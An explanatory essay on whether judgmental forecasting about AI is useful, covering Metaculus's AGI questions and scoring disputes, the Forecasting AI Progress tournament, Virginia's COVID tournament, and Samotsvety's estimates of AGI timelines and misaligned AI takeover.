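# Metaculus and Samotsvety forecasters on whether forecasting AI is useful

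## How a forecast about AI is supposed to reach a decision

Judgmental forecasting means assigning probabilities to future events using human judgment rather than a statistical model alone. A forecaster might give a government a 30% chance of falling by December, and later check that number against what happened. Over the past fifteen years or so, the practice has spread from academic research to public websites, where thousands of people compete for accuracy. Some of the best have formed teams that do paid work. Forecasters now give much of their attention to questions about artificial intelligence, such as when AI systems will pass some test, when they might match people at most kinds of work, and whether they could cause a catastrophe.

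People who fund AI safety research or write AI policy have to act on some view of AI's future. A probability from someone with a good forecasting record seems better than a hunch, though forecasters themselves disagree about how often it is. The debate has taken place mostly in two overlapping communities: Metaculus, a platform open to anyone, and Samotsvety, a team of about fifteen people whose members were mostly chosen for their forecasting scores.

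### Metaculus

The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus. Aguirre also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the safety of technologies such as AI. Metaculus resembles a prediction market, but users don't trade. They enter a probability, or a distribution if the question asks for a date or a quantity, and can revise it as often as they like until the question closes.

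Metaculus staff write many of the questions. Any registered user can also propose one, and moderators choose among the proposals and edit them. The hard part is operationalization, which means turning a vague matter into a question with criteria for settling it. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a bad question, and its better version asks for the country's score in a named freedom index in 2050. The better version can be settled, but it is further from what a worried person wants to know. Most operationalizations lose something of this kind, including those about AI.

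Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question, which means declaring its outcome so that forecasts can be scored. If the facts stay unclear, they resolve it as "Ambiguous". If the facts are clear but the question's wording didn't cover them, they annul it. Forecasts aren't scored in either case. Under Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines*, moderators turn down any question that would take an administrator more than about fifteen minutes to resolve, unless it seems important enough to justify the work.

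Outsiders usually quote Metaculus's Community Prediction, a median of users' forecasts that gives recent ones more weight. Because a median is the middle value, a few extreme forecasts hardly move it. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction when a question first opens so that the earliest forecasts don't anchor later ones. AI forecasting bots take part in some of the platform's contests, but the Community Prediction excludes them by default.

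### Keeping score

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), averaged over questions. If a forecaster gives an event an 80% chance, the score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. On questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus reports a Brier score of 0.108 for the Community Prediction, about the same as giving the right answer a 67% chance every time.

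A forecaster is calibrated if events she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for her other probabilities. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful for decisions. Someone who knows only that it rains on three days in ten, and forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning, is perfectly calibrated, but her forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella today.

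### Samotsvety

Samotsvety began as a team of three on a forecasting platform called Foretell. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University, had set up Foretell as a pilot to test whether crowds could inform policy on technology and security. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) describes the platform's early work on scenarios for the AI industry and tension between the United States and China. Foretell was later renamed INFER, and the RAND Corporation, another think tank, took it over.

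The three were Misha Yagudin, who runs Arb Research; Nuño Sempere, a consultant formerly at the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute; and Eli Lifland, who has since worked mainly on AI and contributed to the "AI 2027" scenario. Samotsvety's *Team achievements* lists Lifland first, Sempere second and Yagudin third among all forecasters in INFER's history, based on tallies taken between 2022 and 2024. The three then invited others, mostly people with very strong records and sensible comments on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, and a few from INFER and Metaculus. Some joined through friends. Samotsvety acknowledges that this tilted the group towards effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and takes AI risk unusually seriously.

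Samotsvety won Foretell's 2020 season with a relative score of −0.912, against −0.062 for the runner-up, and the 2021 season with −3.259 against −0.889. A relative score compares a forecaster's Brier scores with other people's on the same questions, and a negative score is better than the crowd's. The scores must be totals, because average Brier scores can't differ by more than 2. A team that beats the crowd can therefore increase its lead by answering more questions, so the margin overstates the difference in skill per question. The margin also depends on when the scores were tallied. *Team achievements* (2022), an older version of the page with these scores, gives −2.43 against −1.039 for 2021, and the often-repeated phrase "twice as good as the next-best team" comes from those figures.

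The forecasters also beat the median individually on Good Judgment Open. Yagudin's Brier score is 0.185, against a median of 0.275 on the same questions; Sempere's is 0.206 against 0.29, and Lifland's is 0.23 against 0.301. (The site adds up the squared errors on both "yes" and "no", so always saying 50% scores 0.5 there rather than 0.25.) Lifland has said that his gap is somewhat inflated because he sometimes picked questions on which the crowd looked badly wrong, after tips from other forecasters. Even allowing for that, it would be hard to attribute these records to luck alone. Jason Matheny, who funded much of the early forecasting research as a US intelligence official and later headed RAND, praised their accuracy and their habit of grading themselves, in remarks that Samotsvety's *Media mentions* reproduces from Vox.

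Samotsvety's track record covers the near future. A question has to resolve before it can be scored, and the seasons that built the team's reputation were a year apart. Its best-known public forecasts were also short-range. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the team put the chance of a nuclear strike on London at about 0.01% for the following month, and later at about 0.02% for the next one to three months. Such forecasts help a Londoner decide whether to leave, but they barely test the forecaster, since someone who had said 1% would have scored almost as well. The team's estimates of AI catastrophe, by contrast, extend as far as 2100.

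### Lifland's three conditions

Lifland was already near the top of these leaderboards when he asked what forecasting was for. He suspected that crowd forecasts could help with important decisions, including those about AI strategy, but he knew of few cases where they had. He counts a forecast as having impact only to the extent that it directly affects an important decision. For that to happen, someone must write questions whose answers bear on the decision, the forecasts must be accurate and trusted enough, and the decision-maker must be willing to use them.

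One of his examples of an important decision is whether researchers working on AI alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) should prepare more for a fast takeoff or a slow one, meaning a quick or a gradual rise to capabilities far beyond human ones. Even an excellent forecast of how many machine-learning papers will appear next year doesn't help them decide. A more relevant question doesn't help either if thirty people glance at it and shift the existing median slightly. Even a careful answer to a relevant question has no effect if the head of the research group has already decided, or sees no reason to believe strangers on a website.

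A forecast must meet all three conditions to reach a decision, so if each held half the time, independently of the others, one forecast in eight would do so. Making good forecasts more accurate doesn't help when no decision depended on the question, which is a problem because forecasters judge their work almost entirely by accuracy.

Lifland thought the second condition often failed, and he blamed incentives he had felt himself. Metaculus rewarded spending a little time on many questions, so he spent several months forecasting every question due to resolve within a year and a half instead of studying a few important ones in depth. He also noticed that when he explained his reasoning, the crowd's forecast moved towards his and his advantage shrank, which gave him a reason not to explain it. But the rationale, meaning the facts and reasons behind a probability, would help a decision-maker trust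 the forecast, especially a decision-maker who disagrees with the crowd.

Lifland said that, as a forecaster, he would not have trusted some of the crowd forecasts that organizations had asked for as a substantial input to an important decision. One reply was that this standard is too high, because the inputs to a hard decision all tend to be poor, and a sensible person collects several with different weaknesses and checks whether they agree. That seems right, but it only lowers how accurate a forecast needs to be, and a forecast must still be of the right quantity to be useful.

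Readers also challenged Lifland on the third condition. He doubted that unwilling decision-makers were the main obstacle, because organizations that already wanted forecasts, such as the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and the research group Rethink Priorities, were not getting good ones. Readers objected that these two are exceptions, and that most institutions would not use a crowd forecast however good it was. Both views can be true. If even the organizations most willing to use forecasts got little from them, the forecasts were not good enough, but other institutions might still ignore better ones.

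### A few large decisions or many small ones

Lifland expects the benefits of forecasting to follow something like a power law, with most of the value coming from a small number of forecasts that change large decisions. He doubts another account, in which no single forecast matters much, but thousands of public probabilities make people a little more careful about evidence and slightly improve a great many minor decisions.

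He gave three reasons. Some decisions matter far more than others, so effort spread evenly goes mostly to the ones that matter little. Each question also takes a substantial fixed amount of work, because someone has to define it precisely and attract enough reasonable forecasters, and he was not optimistic about reducing that work. Finally, he had trouble thinking of plausible ways most Metaculus questions would affect even a minor decision.

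The argument from cost has weakened the most over time. Bots now produce good forecasts in bulk. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that ten of Metaculus's Pro Forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a gap indistinguishable from chance, compared with about 20 points a year earlier. Finding enough competent forecasters is therefore much less of an obstacle. But someone still has to find out what a decision-maker would act on, because a forecast that doesn't bear on a decision is no more useful for being easy to produce. His third reason rests only on what one person could imagine, though that person had forecast on nearly every short-term question on the site.

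Lifland grants that forecasting also trains people to reason better and helps employers and grantmakers spot talent. His own career is a fair example of both. These side benefits don't depend on anyone acting on a forecast, but he does not regard them as the main case for crowd forecasting.

### The pandemic as a test

Lifland had to look outside AI, to COVID-19, for possible successes. He named three, and the evidence for some goes much further along the chain than the evidence for others.

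One was El Paso, Texas, where he understood that the forecasts had been useful to the local government. The partner was actually a university health centre. Metaculus' *El Paso Series* (2020) set about a dozen questions, written with the centre's administrators to guide decisions there, and offered prizes to forecasters who published their models. Metaculus' *Covid-19 predictions for TTUHSC El Paso* then gave the centre distributions for the date of the peak and for the numbers of patients who would need beds, intensive care and ventilators. The questions were very well aimed, but both documents describe only what the forecasts were for, not what the centre did with them.

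The Virginia Department of Health is by far the best documented case. Starting in April 2021, a tournament called Keep Virginia Safe drew 14,937 forecasts from 224 forecasters on 86 questions. The department's response teams named their priorities and uncertainties, Metaculus proposed dozens of questions, officials ranked and edited them, and Metaculus wrote the final versions. This process is close to an ideal way of meeting Lifland's first condition.

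The tournament's forecasts were reasonably accurate. According to Metaculus's report, the median forecast came within 10% of the true value on 19 of 30 resolved questions about quantities. Forecasts on the seven resolved yes-or-no questions had an average Brier score of 0.15, but that is a very small sample. For 21 of 43 questions about dates and quantities, the outcome fell within the range to which forecasters gave a 50% chance, almost exactly the half that good calibration requires.

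Officials brought the forecasts to planning meetings and, at least once, to the governor. As the Omicron wave approached, the department had models of hospital beds but little information on staff, so it used forecasts of travel nurses' pay instead. Metaculus says these forecasts contributed to decisions on hospital and workforce flexibility, but acknowledges in the same report that few of the questions asked "were linked directly to policy decisions."

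Virginia Department of Health's *Modeling and Foresight during the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022) calls the Metaculus forecasts "incredibly valuable during times of high uncertainty". But the decision it singles out for saving money, a pause in building field hospitals, is one it credits to projections and advice from the University of Virginia and RAND. That decision came in the first months of the pandemic, a year before the Metaculus tournament began. A second tournament ran from January 2023 to April 2024, but officials stopped consulting its forecasts in September 2023, according to Metaculus' *Keep Virginia Safe II* (2023).

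Lifland's last example was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, though he was not sure how much the forecasts had affected its decisions. Metaculus took part in surveys whose results went to the agency every week. *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022) found that combined human forecasts were accurate and often beat computational models, although several of the researchers worked for Metaculus or its competitor Good Judgment. Lifland expected the crowd to do a bit better than the agency's models and experts. He thought that slightly better forecasts, on good but not great questions, would probably not be enough to influence the agency, and that its staff would want to see the reasoning and build up trust over time.

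Public health is a favourable setting for using forecasts in decisions. Officials in Virginia could say which quantities worried them, and the outcomes were usually known within months, soon enough to show whether the forecasters were worth listening to. Lifland expected useful questions to be easier to write for the CDC than for AI safety, where people disagree about what to measure and the outcomes they care about most may be decades away.

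## What Metaculus asks about AI and how accurate the answers have been

Four months before the Virginia tournament began, Metaculus opened one about AI, commissioned by Open Philanthropy and with $50,000 in prizes. According to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), the aim was to collect a very large set of forecasts, train models to combine them well, and so build "a highly accurate map of the future of AI". Officials in Virginia had picked their questions with particular worries in mind, but this map was meant for anyone who might want it.

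The tournament had three rounds of questions, each looking further ahead than the last. Forecasters predicted scores on benchmarks (standard tests of what AI systems can do), the power of chips and supercomputers, the number of papers in various subfields, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. Some questions would not resolve until after the prizes had gone out. Metaculus told entrants that these might be the most important ones for understanding the future of AI. Forecasters had to answer them to be eligible for a prize, but the answers did not count towards their score, so careless answers would not hurt their chances of winning.

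Later series are smaller, and several are based on other people's views of which questions matter. Metaculus' *Future of AI* (2024), which had 20 questions in July 2026, uses questions that Gavin Leech, David Mathers and two of Samotsvety's founders, Sempere and Yagudin, had identified for Arb Research. Its aim is "more accurate models of future AI progress", and its subjects include frontier models, the labs' safety teams and the EU's AI Act. In *Long list of AI questions*, the Arb team had recommended that Open Philanthropy use the questions in forecasting and research projects. The team admitted that its distinction between questions fit for a tournament and those too hard to resolve was fairly arbitrary, and thought that fewer would suit Metaculus than Manifold, a prediction-market site with looser rules.

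Two Metaculus question series from 2025 are based on scenarios. *Forecast AI 2027* (ChristianWilliams, 2025) announced one on milestones from the scenario Lifland helped write, in which AI agents begin automating AI research in 2027. The other, AI Pathways, accompanies two imagined futures up to 2035, one built on powerful but controllable "tool AI" and the other on defensive technology. Foresight Institute's *Two new AI futures mapped out* describes these futures as starting points for critique and offers $5,000 for comments on the forecasts. Metaculus also used the name AI Pathways for a 2023 workshop with the Future of Life Institute, meant to support US policymakers. Only five or six people forecast on the average workshop question, and Metaculus warned readers not to treat the results as fully authoritative.

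Metaculus' *5 years after AGI* contains questions about the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, in the hope that society can plan for it. Few people answer such questions. By mid-2026, 18 forecasters had given a figure for world income per head five years after AGI, while about 1,900 had given a date for AGI itself.

### When Metaculus expects AGI

Metaculus has two well-known AGI questions, which use different definitions but both require a single unified software system. Aguirre posted *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* in January 2020. To qualify, the system must pass a Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person in conversation. It must also resolve ambiguous pronouns about as well as people, score well on the SAT mathematics section after seeing fewer than ten such exams in training, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge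 from less than 100 hours of play.

The criteria for the "first general AI system" are stricter. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which participants can exchange images and audio as well as text, and the judges try hard to identify the machine. It must also score highly on a broad academic exam and on programming problems, and direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car. Manifold has a copy of the question with the same criteria.

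In February 2025 the Community Prediction for Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* was 4 April 2030. It moved to June 2033 by late October 2025, then back to 8 November 2030 in mid-2026 and 15 April 2030 on 6 December 2026, eleven days later than the February 2025 prediction. All these dates fall within the crowd's own uncertainty in February 2025, when the middle half of its distribution ran from October 2026 to April 2038. People usually quote only the single date, but someone who had planned for the whole range would have had little reason to change the plan.

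The median forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI has moved later overall. It was 11 December 2026 in December 2024, 17 October 2027 in October 2025, and 3 September 2027 in mid-2026. Over the same period, AI systems went from struggling with research-level mathematics to solving most of a benchmark of such problems, so the question's criteria are a more likely reason for the delay than slow progress. Labs have little commercial reason to train a system on an old Atari game with limited playing time or to stage a formal Turing test, and the question stays open until some system meets every condition. Precise criteria made the question possible to settle, but the date now depends partly on whether anyone runs the tests.

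The dates also aren't very consistent with each other. In mid-2026, Metaculus listed a median of 28 months between weakly general AI and the first superintelligence. Adding that to September 2027, the median date for weakly general AI, puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the crowd's date at the time for the first general AI. Medians don't strictly add up like this, and only 357 people had answered the question about the gap. Still, it is hard to see how one person could hold all three views, and anyone who bases a plan on several Metaculus medians should check that they are consistent.

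### The dispute over "near chance"

Nobody can score the AGI date forecasts yet, so the case for trusting them rests on AI questions that have resolved. In early 2023, a critic reported that the Community Prediction's Brier score on such questions was 0.237, slightly better than the 0.25 earned by forecasting 50% every time. The critic concluded that the crowd's yes-or-no forecasts were "near chance".

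Metaculus objected that this figure came from a small subset of its questions. Its staff scored the forecasts on all 64 resolved yes-or-no questions about AI, on which 2,052 people had made 10,497 forecasts, and got 0.207. A second aggregate, the Metaculus Prediction, gives more weight to people with good records and pushes the combined forecast away from 50%. It scored 0.182.

They also argued that 0.207 is further from chance than it looks. If an event has probability p and a forecaster says exactly p, her squared error is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. On average that comes to p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and above 0.207 whenever p is between about 29% and 71%. So even a forecaster who knew every probability exactly would average worse than 0.207 on questions that all fell in that range. Someone who gave random probabilities would average 0.33. The staff then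 simulated the 64 outcomes as if the crowd's probabilities had been exactly right, and in nearly a quarter of the simulations the crowd scored worse than it actually had.

The argument is sound, but it mostly defends the crowd's calibration. Someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning could make the same argument if it rained on 30% of days. A decision-maker wants to know how well the forecasts distinguish what will happen from what won't, and a score of 0.207 is what someone would get by giving the right answer about a 55% chance every time. For all Metaculus questions that resolved in 2021, the equivalent was 67%. Metaculus may well be right to suspect that AI questions are harder than most, but that doesn't make the forecasts more informative.

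Always answering 50% is also an easy baseline to beat, because predicted developments in AI often fail to arrive on time. In 2021, the forecaster Charles Dillon looked at 41 resolved questions about whether some development would occur by a given date. The crowd expected about 17 to occur, and 11 did. Answering 27% to all of them would have given a Brier score of 0.196, while Dillon put the crowd's score on AI questions at 0.203. Nobody knew the 27% in advance, but a forecaster who suspected that things generally take longer than announced might have guessed close to it.

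Metaculus did better on its 88 numerical questions, which include dates. For every value in a question's range, the staff took the probability the forecast gave to the outcome being no higher than that value, then averaged the Brier scores of these implied forecasts. The Community Prediction's average error was 0.096, compared with 0.172 for a forecast that spreads its probability evenly over the range. When the staff resampled the questions, the Community Prediction lost its lead over the even spread less than 0.1% of the time, so luck is a very poor explanation for the gap. But the gap is less impressive if question writers set ranges that include very unlikely values, because those make the even spread easier to beat.

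The Metaculus Prediction had a slightly larger error here, 0.103. Peter Mühlbacher, a Metaculus research scientist who wrote the analysis with two colleagues, said that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst numerical questions and that pushing its forecasts further from the middle made this worse. The staff also acknowledged that a good record across questions ranging from export bans to the popularity of research fields does not guarantee accuracy on any particular question, such as the date of AGI.

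### How the tournament went

Javier Prieto analysed Forecasting AI Progress for its funder, Open Philanthropy (2023). By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously. Prieto used a logarithmic score, which rises with the probability a forecast placed at the true value and is positive if that was more than an even spread would have placed there. The Metaculus Prediction averaged 0.701 when the questions closed, while the average for all numerical questions on the site was 2.17. About 70% of the forecasts had positive scores. Prieto concluded that Metaculus had narrowly beaten chance and done worse than usual despite the prize money.

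Mühlbacher thought the comparison unfair. Many of the tournament's questions closed more than a year before they resolved, which is unusual on Metaculus, where forecasters can often keep revising until the answer is nearly known. Comparing scores at closing time therefore means comparing forecasts made a year ahead with forecasts made at the last minute. He preferred to average the score over a question's whole life, though he expected a qualitatively similar result. Prieto had found no sign that forecasts made longer before resolution scored worse, which counts against the objection, but 69 questions might be too few to reveal a moderate effect.

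Mühlbacher also warned against reading too much into the 70%. For example, the sum of two dice has eleven possible values. A perfect forecast gives a probability above 1/11 to each sum from 5 to 9 and below 1/11 to the others. Those five sums come up 67% of the time, so a perfect forecaster would beat the even spread only that often.

Across all the questions, Prieto found no bias towards faster or slower progress, but only because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of papers. They also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, by an amount that chance could explain. The benchmark errors matter most to someone worried about what AI systems will be able to do. Prieto doubted that some of the other measures had much to do with AI, since the supercomputers in the rankings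 mostly run scientific simulations and the number of new papers over six months may depend on when conferences fall. Mühlbacher wondered whether the pattern was a statistical accident, and asked Prieto how likely Metaculus was to underestimate benchmark progress again on the next batch of questions.

Lifland had expected little from the tournament before these results came out. It was the best-funded project of its kind he knew of, but the questions he looked at in the longest-range round had only 25 to 35 forecasters each. Most of those questions had few comments or none, and when the organizers began requiring three comments, people mostly wrote very short ones with little content. He thought most of the skill lay in extending a trend line and putting a sensible spread around it. He also noticed a question on which the crowd failed to update fully after a system set a new record. He blamed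 the incentives to forecast quickly and keep quiet, which he had felt himself.

Prieto's data fit part of this explanation. Questions with more forecasters did not get better scores, at least between 25 and 100 people, so a bigger crowd would probably not have helped much. Who the forecasters were and how hard they worked may have mattered more. In an earlier round in 2019 and 2020, a group of top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts averaged 1.766 on numerical questions, two and a half times the tournament's score. This is weak evidence at most, because only 11 of those questions had resolved and they were different from the tournament's.

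Metaculus has since changed some of the incentives. Its *Labor Automation Tournament*, launched in 2026 with $35,000 in prizes, covers how AI will change work and is meant for workers, employers, educators and policymakers. The tournament ranks comments by the quality of their reasoning, whether or not the forecasts turn out right. Its largest forecasting prize is for questions that resolve after 2031, which gives forecasters a reason to take long-range questions seriously, although they won't receive the money until 2036.

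### Since 2023

Most of Prieto's questions resolved before GPT-4 came out or soon after. The best evidence on later years does not cover Metaculus. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts by superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events), AI experts, the public, AI company leaders and himself with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

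The forecasting errors on benchmarks were large. In August 2025, Todd, on a panel of forecasters, predicted that AI would score 32% by the end of 2026 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and most of the panel expected less. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, like those with a Millennium Prize, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-found solution to one such problem in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

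These errors are related. Progress sped up in 2024, and Todd says it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the slower and faster trends. Anyone who made that one mistake would have underestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. Lifland had complained that the tournament's questions were mostly about extending a trend, but in 2025 the hard part was choosing which trend to extend.

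Outside the benchmarks, the record is mixed. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. But most forecasters correctly expected AI to have no large effect on employment or economic growth by now. Some forecasts were also too fast. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and they raised that figure to about 75% in July 2026.

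Todd's results make it more likely that the benchmark bias Prieto found was real, because other skilled forecasters erred in the same direction a few years later. The Metaculus crowd may have made the same mistake. During 2025, while AI was overtaking the panel's forecasts, the crowd moved its date for general AI three years further away. That is only suggestive, since the question also depends on robots and a Turing test. Metaculus's recent research on accuracy has mostly been about bots. *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) summarizes 11 analyses of how well bots forecast and how to build better ones, and the results Wilson reported in December cover the same topics. Mühlbacher's question to Prieto therefore still has no direct answer, but Metaculus could provide one by scoring the benchmark questions that have resolved since June 2023.

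## Samotsvety's estimates of AI catastrophe and how much weight they bear

Samotsvety's members read about AI risk together before forecasting it, which Metaculus does not require of users who forecast the date of AGI. They spent a few weekly meetings on Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a long report on the chance that AI systems will seek power in ways nobody intended and permanently disempower humanity. Lifland expected his teammates to be very sceptical, but almost all of them gave at least a 5% chance of this happening by 2070, and many gave 10% or more.

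### The 2022 survey

Lifland mentioned this reaction in a review of the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, and another forecaster, Peter Wildeford, asked for the team's numbers. The FTX Foundation, a funder interested in AI risk, separately requested forecasts on three questions. In September 2022 Lifland asked the team five questions, and 11 members, including Lifland, answered.

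The two questions that Wildeford prompted are about misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human aims take control from humanity, and transformative AI, which usually means AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The takeover question uses Carlsmith's term "APS-AI" for highly capable systems that can make plans and understand their strategic situation. The foundation's three questions are about AGI, which it defined roughly as AI that changes the world as much as cheap AI that could replace all human labour would.

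Samotsvety published the results with separate figures for five members who had not been highly engaged in effective altruism before they joined:

| Event | Condition | All 11 | The five | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI takeover by 2100 | No catastrophe before APS-AI | 25% | 14% | 3–91.5% |
| Transformative AI by 2100 | No catastrophe before transformative AI | 81% | 86% | 45–99.5% |
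| Existential catastrophe from AI | AGI developed by 2070 | 38% | 23% | 4–98% |
| AGI within 20 years | None | 32% | 26% | 10–70% |
| AGI by 2100 | None | 73% | 77% | 45–80% |

The two catastrophe figures are easy to misquote. The 38% is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe, with or without a takeover, if AGI arrives by 2070. The 25% is the probability of an AI takeover by 2100, and it does not assume that AGI arrives.

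Lifland calculated the separate figures because he knew readers might suspect the team of sharing a movement's worries. The five forecasters were much less worried than the whole team, but they thought AGI and transformative AI slightly more likely by 2100. So they differed from the team mostly on how dangerous advanced AI would be.

The five forecasters' lower figures fit the suspicion that recruiting through effective altruism raised the team's estimates. But five people is a very small sample, and people may also join the movement because they already worry about AI. The five were also no longer outsiders when they answered. They had joined the team, most of the team had at least skimmed the same report, and several of the five had since become more involved in the movement. The figures show that the concern was not confined to committed effective altruists, but not what equally skilled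 forecasters who had never joined such a team would have said.

### How eleven forecasts become one

Lifland combined the forecasts by dropping the highest and the lowest and taking the geometric mean of odds of the rest. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 20% corresponds to odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The calculation involves converting each of the n remaining probabilities to odds, multiplying the odds together, taking the nth root, and converting the result back to a probability.

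Samotsvety did not publish the individual forecasts from 2022, but it did publish those from a smaller exercise in January 2023. Eight members gave these probabilities of AGI by 2030: 39%, 28%, 26%, 35%, 40%, 33%, 20% and 23%. The geometric mean of their odds is about 0.429, which corresponds to a probability of 30.0%. Leaving out the highest and lowest forecasts gives 30.4%, so trimming makes little difference when forecasters roughly agree.

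Very confident forecasts strongly affect a geometric mean of odds, which is a good reason to drop the extremes before averaging. The two most extreme answers to the question about existential catastrophe were 4% and 98%, and the geometric mean of their odds gives a probability of 59%. If the more worried forecaster had said 99.8%, which hardly anyone could tell apart from 98% by introspection, the result would have been 82%.

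On the takeover question, the lowest forecast was 3% and the highest was 91.5%. The team's figure of 25% excludes both. Those two forecasts alone combine to 37%, but including them with the other nine would raise the team's figure only to about 27%, because one is far below 25% and the other far above it. The figure is therefore fairly robust to whether the extremes are included, but it does not show how widely the forecasters disagreed.

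### The 2023 update and later forecasts

Samotsvety made the January 2023 forecasts because Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, wanted them for a literature review. The new definition of AGI was a system that can pass an adversarial Turing test (one whose judges try hard to unmask the machine) against a person who is better at answering questions than 95% of the population and can consult experts. At least half of the judges must rate the machine as more human than at least a third of the human participants. Samotsvety recognized that judges might still unmask an AI long after it became very capable and valuable, and told forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition.

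On average, the eight forecasters gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. The 31% is a plain average, so it differs slightly from the 30% above. The published median date of 2041 is the average of the eight individual medians. Six of these fall between 2034 and 2039, and the other two, 2050 and 2060, make the average later.

Samotsvety describes its 2022 figures as "a bit lower" than these, which understates the change. In September the team had given AGI a 32% chance by late 2042. Four months later, its average forecaster thought AGI about as likely as not by 2041. The new definition may explain some of this, but the team gave other reasons. Members had had more time to think, including about whether they were hearing a biased selection of arguments. They had used the latest systems and watched others build on them, and Microsoft was discussing investing billions more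 in OpenAI. Some still gave substantial weight to statistical rules of thumb that favour later dates, but the group had moved towards imagining AI progress year by year, along with possible interruptions such as a war over Taiwan.

Seven Samotsvety members later contributed to *How likely are various precursors of existential risk*, which estimates the chance that various catastrophes will directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next decade. By January 2026, Lifland had pushed back his median date for a superhuman coder, meaning an AI better than the best engineers at an AI company, to early 2032, according to FutureSearch, a company that worked with him on the AI 2027 timeline forecasts.

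The closest thing to a successor is Sentinel, a separate organization that watches for emerging global catastrophes. In *Sentinel Funding Memo*, Sempere and Sur (2024) describe themselves as its cofounders and say that all four of its forecasters at the time were Samotsvety members. Sempere was still writing Sentinel's weekly roundup in April 2026.

In spring 2026, five Sentinel forecasters estimated when an AI system would be much better than the best human at every cognitive task, assuming no catastrophe and no deliberate slowdown. Their medians were 2030, 2030, 2031, 2038 and 2050, which makes the middle estimate 2031, though the newsletter first printed 2039 by mistake. One forecaster gave "never" as the date by which such a system would be 90% likely. When a reader asked for a more concrete definition of superintelligence, Sentinel replied that it made little sense to labour over one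 in a weekly newsletter. The reader answered that their own date could be anything from a few years to a few centuries away, depending on the definition.

Nobody can score these dates yet. Sentinel has said its forecasters work on the time-scales that best suit judgmental forecasting. That is a fair description of its forecasts about shipping or ceasefires, but much less so of its forecast about superintelligence.

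### Whom Lifland would trust

When Lifland published the 2022 results, he also ranked the sources he would defer to on AI risk. His first choice was individuals with generally great judgment who had spent a very long time forecasting AI risk, such as Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, who wrote a long report on when transformative AI might arrive. He ranked Samotsvety, his own team, second and a group of superforecasters third, though he admitted to bias in comparing those two. His fourth choice was AI experts who had good judgment but had spent little time on such forecasts. He was least sure about their rank and thought they might belong as high as second.

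He gave little weight to anything else, including Metaculus, mainly because of the incentives he had complained about before. He guessed that fewer than one in five of Metaculus's AI forecasters had done work equivalent to reading Carlsmith's report. Metaculus also combines forecasts from anyone who makes an account, while Samotsvety selects people with strong records. He discounted large surveys of AI researchers because most don't see forecasting the effects of very powerful AI as part of their job, and he thought many don't have great judgment.

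Lifland's ranking favors good general judgment and time spent on the subject. Samotsvety's forecasters clearly have good general judgment, at least on short-range questions. They are weaker on time spent, since some only skimmed Carlsmith's report or watched a presentation of it, and only about five had some expertise in AI. They were probably still better prepared than the typical Metaculus forecaster, but much less prepared than Carlsmith or Cotra. Carlsmith's report originally put the risk at only about 5% by 2070. Samotsvety's 25% estimate is for a different date, but a reader who followed Lifland's ranking would not simply adopt it.

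The missing rationales are a bigger problem. Lifland said that the forecasters didn't have time to write them up, and pointed readers to his own reasons for a 35% chance of takeover by 2100. Rationales from the whole team would have shown why one member said 3% and another 91.5%. The two may have disagreed about how hard it is to align AI, or understood "takeover" differently. Without their reasons, readers can judge the team's estimates only by its record on short-range forecasts.

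Later evidence supports Lifland's emphasis on knowledge of the subject, though not the exact ranking. Todd scored recent forecasts and found that AI experts were closer to actual progress than superforecasters were, which is a reason to rank the experts above third. But those forecasts were about what AI can do, and someone who predicts that well can still be wrong about whether AI leads to catastrophe.

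### Sempere's objections

In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere (2023) questioned how much a record like Samotsvety's shows. He and Yagudin, who gave early input on the essay, are two of Samotsvety's three founders.

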